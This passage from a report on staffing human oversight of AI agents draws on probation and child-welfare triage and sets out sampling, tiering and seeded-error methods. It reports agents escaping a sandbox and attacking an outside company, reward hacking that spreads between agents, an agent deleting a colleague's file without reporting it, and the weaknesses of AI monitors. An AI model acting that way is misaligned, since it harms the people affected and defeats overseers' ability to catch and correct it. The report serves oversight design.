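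Moving ten reviews to the low-risk tier means that 0.38 more failures a day go unreviewed, or about 95 over a year of 250 working days. In return, the overseer learns whether that tier is in fact low-risk. The 0.2% figure may have come from an early test or a guess, and an overseer who reviews only high-risk runs will never find out if it is wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the low-risk tier would contain 9.5 failures a day. That overseer would be reviewing 2.0 of 11.5 daily failures while believing the total was 3.9.

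Sampling can take months to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.2% one. In 20 working days, the overseer reads 200 low-risk runs. The chance of finding at least one failure is 87% if the true rate is 1% and 33% if it is 0.2%, so a single failure is only weak evidence of the higher rate. After 100 days and 1,000 runs, the overseer should expect ten failures at the higher rate and two at the lower one. An organisation that investigated after finding five or more would have a 97% chance of detecting the higher rate and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate were the lower one. These figures assume that the overseer recognises every failure in the sample, so sampled runs deserve a more careful reading than most.

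If low-risk runs turned out to fail 1% of the time, the ranking would stay the same, because high-risk runs would still be four times as likely to fail. But it would show that the organisation has too few reviewers or that its tiers don't account for some cause of failure, which the sampled failures might reveal. After the first 100 days, the overseer could cut the sample to two runs a day. Sampling at that rate would mean missing about 19 failures a year, and the overseer would take longer to notice any later change in the failure rate.

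### The Philadelphia low-intensity trial

Triage also requires giving most cases less attention. To test the effect of doing so, Philadelphia's probation department assigned about 400 low-risk people to each of two officers in October 2007, and compared these people with similar people under ordinary supervision. CrimeSolutions describes this as the first randomised trial of low-intensity probation or parole at any level of risk.

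The department identified low-risk people with a random forest, a forecasting model in which many decision trees each vote on an outcome. The model used the two-year records of people the department had recently supervised. It forecast whether someone would be charged with murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sex crime within two years. A case was eligible if more than half of the trees voted that the person would not be charged with any of these crimes.

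The department started with 12,233 cases involving 7,830 people, and the model narrowed these to 2,859 cases. Staff then excluded people who had less than 60 days of supervision left, were under court order to be in a specialist unit, or were already in a low-risk caseload. They also excluded people with a recent arrest that might have put them in breach of their sentence. That left 1,559 people, of whom 800 went to the low-intensity group and 759 to ordinary supervision.

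People in the low-intensity group were scheduled to visit the office every six months and to phone in about midway between visits. Their officer tested them for drugs only if a court had ordered it, and sought a warrant only after six months without contact. Anyone with a new arrest went back to ordinary supervision. The low-intensity group saw their officer an average of 2.4 times a year, compared with 4.5 times for the ordinary group.

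*The APPD Randomized Controlled Trial in Low Risk Supervision* (Ahlman and Kurtz, 2008) is the department's own account of the results after a year. It counts office visits differently, per three months of active supervision without an arrest, and reports one visit compared with 2.4. By either measure, contact fell by roughly half.

| | Low-intensity group | Ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 123 (15.4%) | 110 (14.5%) |
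| Arrest for a serious offence | 8 (1.0%) | 13 (1.7%) |
| Warrant for losing contact | 61 (7.6%) | 89 (11.7%) |
| Scheduled for at least one drug test | 15% | 38% |

Neither difference in arrests is statistically significant. The difference in warrants is significant, and Ahlman and Kurtz count it as a benefit, but the two groups had different rules. People with two appointments a year had few to miss, and their officers waited six months before seeking a warrant, so they would probably have had fewer warrants even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Arrests are a better measure here because they depend less on the officer.

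The trial was too small to support Ahlman and Kurtz's conclusion that the results "clearly indicate" that large caseloads don't increase the risk of arrest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in arrests runs from 2.7 percentage points fewer in the low-intensity group to 4.4 points more, and an increase of 4.4 points would mean 30% more people arrested. The evidence on serious offences is even weaker, because only 21 people in total were arrested for them. The result is compatible with anything from a 76% fall to a 40% rise. The department would have needed more than 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of serious arrests.

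The trial may also understate any effect, because about 18% of the low-intensity group never received low-intensity supervision. Some of them had court orders for drug treatment, and managers decided within weeks that an officer with 400 cases couldn't monitor treatment closely enough. The researchers rightly still counted these people in the low-intensity group, since removing them could have made the two groups less comparable. A follow-up at 18 months again found no increase in offending, which is reassuring, though the sample was no larger.

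Four hundred cases per officer is twice Burrell's ceiling for low-risk cases, but it is feasible because each case takes so little time. At 2.4 visits per case, an officer has about 960 visits a year, or roughly four per working day. Each case would get just under four hours a year, based on the 1,566 hours Indiana allows for casework.

The trial supports caseloads of this size only for people like those in it. "Low risk" meant unlikely to commit a serious crime, and about 15% were still arrested for something within a year. Nobody forecast to be high risk took part. The remaining uncertainty also matters more for high-risk people, because the same proportional rise in serious offences would cause far more deaths and injuries. A 40% rise from 1.7% means 0.7 more people per hundred arrested for a serious offence, while the same rise from 17% would mean seven more. Philadelphia's trial of intensive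 supervision for high-risk people found no benefit from adding contact, but it didn't test reducing contact. The low-intensity trial also compared light supervision with very light supervision, since people in the ordinary group saw their officer only about once every 12 weeks.

### Triage across England and Wales

Probation in England and Wales has reduced contact on a much larger scale and with much less testing. Since 2022, a framework that gives each unit a colour rating has let overloaded units pause some work. According to the National Audit Office, amber units may replace some face-to-face supervision with phone calls. Red units may also stop running accredited programmes, the courses meant to reduce reoffending. In an average month of 2024–25, 18 of the 108 units were red, and 12 of those were in London.

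*Probation Reset Implementation Evaluation* (Miller and Cullen, 2026), a Ministry of Justice study, describes how the Reset scheme works in practice. During the final third of a community sentence, suspended sentence or prison licence, officers stop scheduled contact and switch to "reactive management", in which they respond to new information but don't go looking for it. The scheme exempts people whom staff rate as a very high risk of serious harm, people with an active child protection flag, and people whom several agencies manage jointly because of violent or sexual offences. At the end of 2025, contact was suspended for 42,895 people, a quarter of everyone supervised in the community.

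The Philadelphia trial offers little support for this. Philadelphia used a forecast to choose people and kept seeing them. Reset chooses people mainly by how far they are through their sentence, and it stops most scheduled contact. People rated as a high risk of serious harm are eligible for Reset unless another exemption applies. Impact, the later scheme for lower-risk people, selects people more like the Philadelphia trial did, but it goes further by ending supervision early.

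### Why officers with high-risk cases stayed overloaded

Probation officers' average workload stayed at 118% of capacity even though the framework already let units drop work. Much of the dropped work belonged to other staff. Specialist facilitators run accredited programmes, and less qualified staff supervise many of the lower-risk people. The time those staff saved could not go to high-risk cases, which only qualified officers can take and which were a growing share of the total. In March 2025, the service had 5,636 qualified officers, 1,479 short of its target, and training a new one takes up to 27 months.

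Reset applied to only some of their cases. Suppose an officer at 118% spends a fifth of their hours on eligible cases, and a third of those hours fall in the last third of the sentence. If Reset cuts those hours by 75%, the officer's total workload drops by 5%, to 112%. If all of the officer's cases were eligible, it would drop by 25%, to about 89%. The people who most need an experienced officer are the least likely to be eligible, so triage gives the least relief to the officers who supervise them.

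The 75% in this example comes from Miller and Cullen, who found that recorded hours on people in Reset were on average 75% lower than on similar cases before the scheme began. But practitioners said that when a case moved into Reset, they often received a new one. New cases take more work than cases near their end, and prisons were releasing people early at the same time. The recorded hours also leave out informal work. Some practitioners kept checking on people after they were supposed to stop, and a few ignored the scheme altogether.

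An organisation that gives its AI agents' routine work lighter review could make the same mistake. If only two engineers can judge changes to the payment system, they gain no time when other staff stop reading meeting summaries. And if managers use the time saved to add more agents, the reviewers will be as busy as before and more runs will go unread.

### What happens to the cases left out

Some practitioners admitted to artificially raising people's risk levels to keep them under supervision. They may have been right about those people, but the practice weakens triage for everyone else. In the earlier example, suppose worried colleagues move another 50 ordinary low-risk runs into the high-risk tier. The tier would then contain 100 runs and 2.1 expected failures. An overseer with 50 reviews could check only half of the tier, and would reach about 1.05 failures a day instead of 2.0.

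The opposite also happened, and one probation officer told the researchers that once someone was in Reset, "in my mind, they're off my caseload". Practitioners could no longer notice signs they used to pick up in person, such as a change in appearance or the smell of alcohol, and depended on the police and other agencies to tell them about trouble. Some regions received police reports daily, but elsewhere information came late or not at all. One practitioner described a man with a history of domestic violence who broke his conditions several times. Several victims had made reports, but there was no arrest or child protection order, and his probation contact stayed suspended.

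These accounts come from 103 interviews with people who volunteered, so they can't show how common such problems are. For people with sentences of 12 months or more, the rate of recall to prison in the last third of the licence was stable before and after Reset began, which seems more reassuring. But recalls, like counts of breaches, depend on what staff notice, so the rate could stay stable even if behaviour got worse. Miller and Cullen note that their design can't establish cause and effect.

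In *Efficiency and resilience of the Probation Service* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee, the House of Commons committee that scrutinises public spending, questioned the government's approach. It objected that people classed as low-risk often need support to keep them from reoffending, and that planned changes will probably reduce their supervision, according to its press release (copied by Wired-Gov as *Probation services pushed to the brink of collapse in England and Wales*). The committee wanted the government to set clear thresholds for how much risk it would accept.

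Ranking people by risk alone does have the weakness this objection describes. The rule is to rank by harm prevented, and someone may be low risk because an officer helps them keep a home and stay in treatment. Practitioners made a similar point to Miller and Cullen about people with low risk but high needs, many of them women. An AI agent's record can mislead in the same way. If its runs rarely fail because a person corrects its plans each morning, its record will be out of date once it moves to a tier without that check.

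In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jo Farrar, the Ministry of Justice's most senior official, defended Reset and Impact as ways to let officers focus on high-risk offenders, and said appointments with those offenders had increased. That is a good reason to try the schemes, but it doesn't show how everyone else fared. Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Ministry of Justice* (2026) quotes the committee's chair as writing in May 2026, when Reset was two years old, that the ministry's plans for monitoring and evaluation were "still being developed".

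HM Inspectorate of Probation takes a more favourable view of narrowing the work. The chief inspector wrote in response to the committee that probation gets better results, with less risk of harm and better safeguarding, where it can focus on "doing fewer things well". He or she advised ministers to concentrate on the most essential work until the service recovers. This doesn't really contradict the committee, because inspectors judge the work that staff do, which may well improve when they do less of it. The committee was asking about people who no longer get much of that work.

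A threshold of the kind the committee wanted is easy to write for AI agents. In the earlier example, it could be five failures in 1,000 randomly chosen low-risk runs. The organisation would have to decide beforehand what it will do when the count reaches five, such as pausing that type of work or paying for more reviewers.

### Scores for reports of child abuse

Child protection hotline workers decide which reports to investigate, and some agencies give them a computer-generated risk score to help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers can look up hundreds of pieces of information about a family, including criminal records and earlier reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that this is too much to use systematically on each call, so the county introduced a tool that reduces it to one score. County guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is among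 the highest, but the worker still has a say.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises research on how Allegheny's workers use that discretion. Decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased. Workers reduced the bias by overruling scores they thought were wrong, even though they had very little information about how the tool worked. Many considered it unreliable, and they made a game of guessing what produced a given score. Their corrections are encouraging, but a reviewer who has to guess how a score works will probably also overrule some good ones.

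Two randomised trials have tested whether such scores help. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one at a child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. When workers had access to a risk tool, 21% fewer children went to hospital with injuries. Hospital records are a much better measure than repeat reports, because they don't depend on whether the agency noticed anything. The size of the effect is less certain, since earlier versions of the paper reported 29%.

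In an early version of the analysis, workers who had the tool were less likely than others to investigate families with high scores and more likely to investigate families with low ones. One possible explanation for why the score still helped them is that it covered the family's history, which left them more time to think about what the caller was describing. Grimon and Mills conclude that an algorithm can improve decisions even when people don't follow it by rote.

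The other trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there used the score more as expected. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster placements, little changed for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. But later reports are a weaker measure than injuries, partly because a child in foster care is no longer in the home that a neighbour or teacher might have reported.

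Workers are most likely to be right to overrule a score when they have information it leaves out. Suppose a family's records give a 2% chance that a child is in serious danger. A teacher then reports a type of burn that is 20 times as common among children in danger as among other children. The report raises the odds from about 0.02 to 0.41, a 29% chance. The worker should investigate, even though the score may have been right based on the records alone. Overruling a score on a general impression is harder to justify, because caseworkers' own ratings predicted later reports poorly in the study by Dorsey and colleagues.

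An organisation could let overseers add any agent run to the review list but ask for a written reason before they remove one. Removing a bad run may let a failure through, whereas adding a sound one wastes only a few minutes. If the runs overseers add fail far more often than 0.2% of the time, the overseers are noticing something the tiers miss, and the organisation should find out what. If the added runs fail no more often than the rest, the overseers are using up reviews that should go to high-risk runs.

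### Tiers for agents

Philadelphia could build its tiers from years of records. Few organisations have similar records for their agents, so they will have to start from features of the work that plausibly affect the terms in the rule. Three of these features seem especially useful.

| | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Deleting a draft that a colleague can restore | Sending money that the bank can't recall |
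| Reach | Changing one person's spreadsheet | Emailing every customer |
| Novelty | The 500th invoice of a familiar kind | The first invoice in a new currency |

A failure does more harm if it is hard to undo or affects many people, and reversibility also determines when a review has to happen. An action that is hard to undo and affects many people needs approval beforehand. For unfamiliar work that is easy to undo, reviewing the finished result is usually enough. Familiar work that is easy to undo and affects few people can go to the random sample.

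Novelty matters because the organisation doesn't yet know how often agents fail at a new kind of work. If an agent completes ten runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%. New kinds of work should start in a high tier and move down as the evidence builds up. Familiar work should be treated as partly new when the underlying model is updated.

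An action's tier also depends on who else it involves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of agents by how much common governance they have. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. A company can restore its own files from a backup, but once its agent agrees a price with another company's agent, the first company may need the other's consent to get out of the deal.

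Reid and colleagues also point out that programs can check much of what coding agents produce and that errors in it surface quickly, while a qualified practitioner has to assess legal work. An hour of a lawyer's time may therefore cover fewer runs than an hour of a programmer's, even where the risks are equal.

Assigning tiers to actions is safer than assigning them to agents. An agent that tidies files all morning may delete a database in the afternoon, and its good record with files is weak evidence that the deletion is safe. Limits should also apply to totals. If only payments above €1,000 need approval, an agent can send €45,000 in 50 payments of €900 without review. Combinations of harmless-looking steps are harder to catch, as in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues.

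All of this is based on reasoning about how failures do harm. No trial comparable to Philadelphia's has tested such tiers, so an organisation that adopts them is making a sensible guess, which it can later correct using its random sample.

### AI systems as first readers

An organisation could also have another AI system read every run and pass the suspicious ones to a person. That system would examine the 950 low-risk runs too, which addresses the main weakness of fixed tiers. In the X-ray experiments that Luthra and colleagues recorded, the scientist caught only a minority of the specialist agents' known errors and agents caught most of the rest, which gives some reason for optimism about this approach.

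Whether a first reader beats simple tiers depends heavily on how many false alarms it raises. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 3.9 expected failures and 50 human reviews. The detection rates are invented.

| Share of failures flagged | Share of sound runs flagged | Runs flagged per day | Failures the overseer reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | 43 | 2.7 |
| 70% | 10% | 102 | 1.3 |
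| 55% | 4% | 42 | 2.1 |

In the top row, the overseer can read all the flagged runs, which reaches more failures than the 2.0 from reviewing the high-risk tier and leaves seven reviews for a random sample. In the middle row, the reader flags just as many failures but raises so many false alarms that the overseer can open only half of the flagged runs. In that case, the organisation would do better with its simple tiers.

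A good first reader also increases the share of failures among the runs people see. In the top row, about one in 16 flagged runs has failed, compared with one in 256 of all runs. People tend to miss a smaller share of faults when faults are more common, but the benefit may be small in practice. In Yan's experiment, users approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a screening model sent to them.

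Current AI systems also have weaknesses as readers. Language models used as judges tend to favour their own output, though this may not fully carry over from grading answers to checking an agent's log. If a reader does favour work like its own, it will be most lenient with agents that run on the same model. Suppose it flags 90% of ordinary failures but only 20% of those that look like its own work, and the two kinds are equally common. It then catches 55% overall, as in the bottom row, and barely improves on the simple tiers. A reader from a different developer may help, unless the two models miss the same failures.

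A monitor built on interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, might detect problems that the agent's log doesn't show. But Reid and colleagues note that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last. An organisation would have to measure how often the monitor misses problems or raises false alarms, and measure again whenever the model changes.

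For now, a first reader is safer as an addition to fixed tiers than as a replacement. It can move a run up the list, while irreversible and far-reaching actions go to a person regardless of its output. Letting it move runs down the list, so that nobody reads them, is a bigger step. Philadelphia did this with a model based on its own cases, then tested the consequences in a randomised trial. An organisation can do something similar by having people read a random sample of the runs its first reader has cleared, without telling them which ones they are.

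## Setting and testing a ratio for AI agents

The probation service in England and Wales had timed its cases for years and still underestimated its staffing needs by a third. An organisation with AI agents has less experience to draw on but, unlike a probation service, it can stop its agents when there is too much to check. It can also give several overseers the same piece of work containing a mistake and see who notices it.

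### How agents differ from people on a caseload

Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. At ten seconds a message, one person would need 194 hours, or almost five working weeks, to read them all.

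Agents usually leave a record of what they did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of agents overstepping their instructions or deceiving users. None of those agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that hid the evidence well would be less likely to appear in the collection. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

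An organisation can pause its agents when an overseer is ill, an option a child welfare agency doesn't have with families. Pausing takes some preparation. Reid and colleagues warn that shutting down an agent may leave any agents it started still running, so the shutdown signal has to reach them too. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may also leave the database in a worse state than letting the agent finish.

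The most important difference for staffing is that agents running on the same model can fail together. Suppose each of 20 agents fails on 1% of days, an average of one failure every five days. If the failures are independent, five or more agents will fail on the same day about once in 700,000 days. If the failures all come from one fault in the shared model, all 20 agents will fail on the same day about once every 100 days. An overseer who can easily handle the average rate will be overwhelmed on that day and will need a way to stop all the agents at once.

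### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also start failing because of what they see other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Each agent had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Agents that broke the rule to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

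In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat from a teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment with the same model, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file. A single one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% rate was high because the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence in their instructions, and 4 of 68 cheated without it.

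Rejecting a cheat did not reliably keep other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 still cheated. An overseer who catches a bad run may therefore also have to keep other agents from reading it. Vaid hasn't tested whether removing rejected work from the file stops the cheating from spreading.

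The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating evidently depends heavily on the task.

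It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the 20,111 agents in the experiments (counted once per round worked) ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often it starts in an organisation's ordinary work.

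For oversight, agents that read each other's work should count as one group. The overseer should sample from every group and be able to pause a whole group at once. If 30% of a group's runs involve cheating, a random sample of nine has a 96% chance of including at least one run with cheating, but by then that share of the group's work is already bad.

### How many runs an overseer has to sample

The rarer failures are, the more an overseer has to read to find one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 test scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it. Among the 20 models tested, the cheating rate ranges from 0.8% to 62.8%.

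The chance that a sample of n runs includes at least one bad run is:

1 − (1 − failure rate)^n

For a 95% chance, the overseer therefore needs:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate)

The table applies this to some of the rates that Gray Swan and Faisal give. In the last column, the reviewer recognises only half of the bad runs they read, which halves the effective failure rate.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs to sample | Runs to sample if the reviewer recognises half |
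|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 373 | 748 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 72 | 145 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 36 | 74 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 15 | 31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 4 | 8 |

At six minutes a run, reading 373 runs takes about 37 hours, and reading 748 takes about 75.

The cheating rates are uncertain. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The overseer would need to sample 249 runs if the true rate were 1.2%, but only 37 if it were 7.8%.

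Rates in test scenarios also can't be taken as rates in use, and they vary a good deal from one test to another. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for five models on cybersecurity tasks. The models attempted to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% (67 of 475) of runs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its estimates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a test by the evaluator METR in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts.

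Test designers also look for situations in which cheating is tempting, and these may be less common in ordinary work. If only one real task in 20 offered such an opportunity, a cheating rate of 4.1% would fall to about 0.2%, and the overseer would have to sample about 1,460 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one that cheated. But agents also fail in other ways, such as misreading an instruction, so the total failure rate could be higher than the test rate.

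An organisation has to estimate its agents' failure rate by sampling their work, because public reports from users don't provide one. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, but nobody has verified them or knows how many runs they came from.

The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose agents work in batches of 20 runs, and in 0.8% of batches a shared fault spoils every run. Overall, 0.8% of runs still fail. But an overseer who reads 19 complete batches, or 380 runs, has only a 14% chance of seeing a failure, because the sample contains only 19 independent chances to find one. Taking each run from a different batch brings the chance back to 95%. A sample should therefore cover many days, tasks and groups of agents, even though reading whole batches is easier.

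### Why the number of agents is a poor unit

The number of agents doesn't show how much work a person has to check. Even agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A person who can do 50 reviews a day could cover about 128 tasks by the first system, or 169 by the second.

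Counting items for review has the same weakness. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a proposal for limiting how much material reaches human reviewers, therefore defines their load as the number of items multiplied by the time each needs at the required depth.

A better unit for agents is the number of decisions that need review in each risk tier, converted into minutes:

daily review time = sum over all tiers of (decisions × share reviewed × minutes per review)

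The numbers in this example are invented.

| Risk tier | Decisions per day | Share reviewed | Minutes per review | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, approved in advance | 12 | All | 8 | 96 minutes |
| Customer documents, reviewed when finished | 40 | Half | 5 | 100 minutes |
| Routine file changes, sampled at random | 600 | 1% | 5 | 30 minutes |

The total is 226 minutes, or 70% of the 323 minutes that an overseer has in the earlier example with 13 agents. Adding another agent would take five more minutes a day if it makes 100 file changes, but 80 if it requests ten payments. The organisation can still tell its managers how many agents each person may oversee, but that number is valid only for one mix of work.

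### A procedure for setting the ratio

The organisation first has to time reviews in each tier. The average time that busy staff take may be too short for the job, as the probation figures showed. Reid and colleagues suggest a way to test oversight that would also help avoid this problem. Reviewers with ample time and resources examine some past cases to establish the right answers, and the organisation compares those answers with what overseers catch at their normal load. If overseers need ten minutes to find what they miss in six, the allowance should be ten.

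Patent offices provide some evidence of what happens when the allowance is too short. Naito reports that when promotions reduce examiners' hours per application, the examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Next, the organisation sets a provisional limit below full utilisation. The 70% in the example comes from the studies of people controlling machines, so it is only a reasonable starting point for people who review agents' work.

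The organisation then needs a cap on the amount of work waiting for review, preferably measured in minutes. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. When the load exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Naito would also cap the load that enters review, because if the work keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only delays the point when it exceeds their capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. If the load from a company's agents doubled every three months, the delay would be three months.

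Naito had in mind patent offices, courts and academic journals, which can't control how many people submit work to them. A company can control how many runs its agents start, so it should be able to enforce a cap more easily. But Naito calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis and tests the design only in a simulation with assumed inputs.

Another simulation supports sending less work to people. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who judges perfectly for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming the reviewer tires, and the numbers don't come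 from real reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also argues that reviewing everything to the same depth leaves less attention for each case, but acknowledges that it hasn't measured how much attention selective review saves.

### Checking whether overseers keep up

Reid and colleagues list six indicators for tracking reviewers' load. Each of them can mislead on its own.

| Indicator | Possible warning sign | Why it can mislead |
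|---|---|---|
| Age of the approval queue | Requests wait longer | Overseers can keep the queue short by skimming |
| Approvals per hour | The number rises | The requests may have become simpler |
| Time spent on each item | It falls | A request may be open on screen while the overseer does something else |
| Escalation rate | More work reaches people | A fall can also be bad, if agents have stopped asking when they should |
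| Override rate | Overseers rarely reject anything | The agents may have improved |
| Seeded errors caught | The share falls | Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Only the last one directly measures whether people catch mistakes. Overseers' confidence would be a poor addition to the list. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible trouble. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a defect.

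Seeding errors makes it practical to measure how many failures an overseer misses. Without seeded errors, a second person would have to reread runs that the overseer has passed. If 0.8% of runs fail and the overseer misses 30% of those, the second person would have to read about 1,200 passed runs to have a 95% chance of including one missed failure. That would take about 120 hours at six minutes a run.

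A test with few seeded errors still gives only a rough estimate of an overseer's catch rate. If an overseer catches 18 out of 20, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%, so the overseer could be missing almost a third of such errors or almost none. Catching 90 out of 100 gives a narrower interval, from about 82% to 95%.

Comparing two ratios takes even more seeded errors. Suppose overseers catch 18 of 20 at the old ratio and 14 of 20 at the new one. Their miss rate has tripled, from 10% to 30%, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24). The organisation would need about 200 seeded errors at each ratio to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%. An overseer who gets one a day would take ten working months to see 200. A team of ten would take one month, though the pooled result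 might hide one person who misses far more than the others.

A manager who raises the ratio whenever the test finds no significant decline could let oversight deteriorate step by step. It is safer to set a maximum acceptable miss rate beforehand and raise the ratio only if the whole confidence interval for the miss rate lies below it. With a limit of 20%, catching 18 of 20 seeded errors wouldn't be enough, because the true miss rate could be as high as 32%. Catching 90 of 100 would be enough, because the interval ends at about 18%. The organisation would then raise the ratio by a modest amount, such as 10%, measure again with new seeded errors, and return to the previous ratio if the result no longer met the limit.

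If an overseer takes on twice as many agents and still misses 10% of failures, twice as many failures get through. An organisation therefore needs to decide how many missed failures it can tolerate in total, especially in tiers where a single one could do serious damage.

The first measurement may be bad even with a light load, as it was in the experiments with one agent. If an overseer misses 40% with two agents, a lower ratio probably won't fix the problem. Better information about each action, overseers who know the work, or fewer permissions for the agents would be more useful.

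A ratio that passes the test may later become unsafe if the overseers' skills decline. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the longer people rely on AI, the more they lose the skills they need for oversight, and propose training and regular rotation. Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions to people so that they stay in practice. The organisation has to subtract the time this takes from the minutes available for reviewing. It should also repeat the measurement at intervals and whenever the underlying model changes.

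The parts of the procedure rest on very different amounts of experience.

| Part | Tried elsewhere | Tried with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Timing the work | Yes, in probation and child welfare | Only in short experiments |
| Staying below full utilisation | Yes, in experiments with people controlling machines | No trial in the research described here |
| Capping the load | Child welfare has legal caseload limits, but Naito's cap is only theoretical | Recommended by Reid and colleagues, who report no trial |
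| Seeding errors | Yes, in mammography and laboratory searches | Researchers have planted errors in short experiments, but not in routine work |
| Raising the ratio in tested steps | No trial in the research described here | No trial in the research described here |

### Objections

Seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones, because people invent the kinds of errors they would look for. If overseers catch 90% of seeded errors but only 60% of real ones, they miss four times as many as the test suggests. Seeding real past failures would help. Vaid found that invented and natural faults can affect agents quite differently. Agents copied a cheat written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but copied one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. However, this result concerns copying, and people might find both kinds of fault equally easy to spot.

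The organisation should seed errors of varying difficulty and look at the results for the hard ones separately. Errors that are equally easy at each ratio allow a fair comparison only if a heavier load affects the detection of easy and hard errors alike. Overloaded reviewers may well start missing subtle errors first. They would still catch nearly all of the obvious ones, so a test with only easy errors would show no decline.

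Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeded errors. If the same fake supplier appears in every seeded invoice, reviewers will soon catch them all and tell their colleagues. Using each seeded error once per team reduces this problem, as does having different people write them. It seems fair for the organisation to tell reviewers that it seeds errors, but it shouldn't tell them when or how many until they have made their decisions.

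Seeding errors also makes failures less rare in the reviewers' work, which helps people notice them. So if the organisation seeds errors for one month and then stops, the miss rate will probably rise. Continuing to seed at the same rate avoids this and may itself keep reviewers more alert. The organisation also has to make sure that a seeded payment doesn't go out if someone approves it, and that other agents can't read the seeded work, because Vaid's results suggest they might copy it.

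A published ratio can also become a target. Once the limit is 20 agents per person, a manager with 12 agents per overseer may look wasteful, even if the work needs all of the overseers' attention. Teams can also get around a limit on the number of decisions by combining 50 changes into one request or moving work into a lower tier. Counting review minutes reduces the incentive to combine changes, and random sampling of the lower tiers can reveal work that doesn't belong there. Publishing the miss rate next to the ratio would also help, because 30 agents per person would look less impressive if overseers missed half of the errors.

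### An experiment to measure the effect of the ratio

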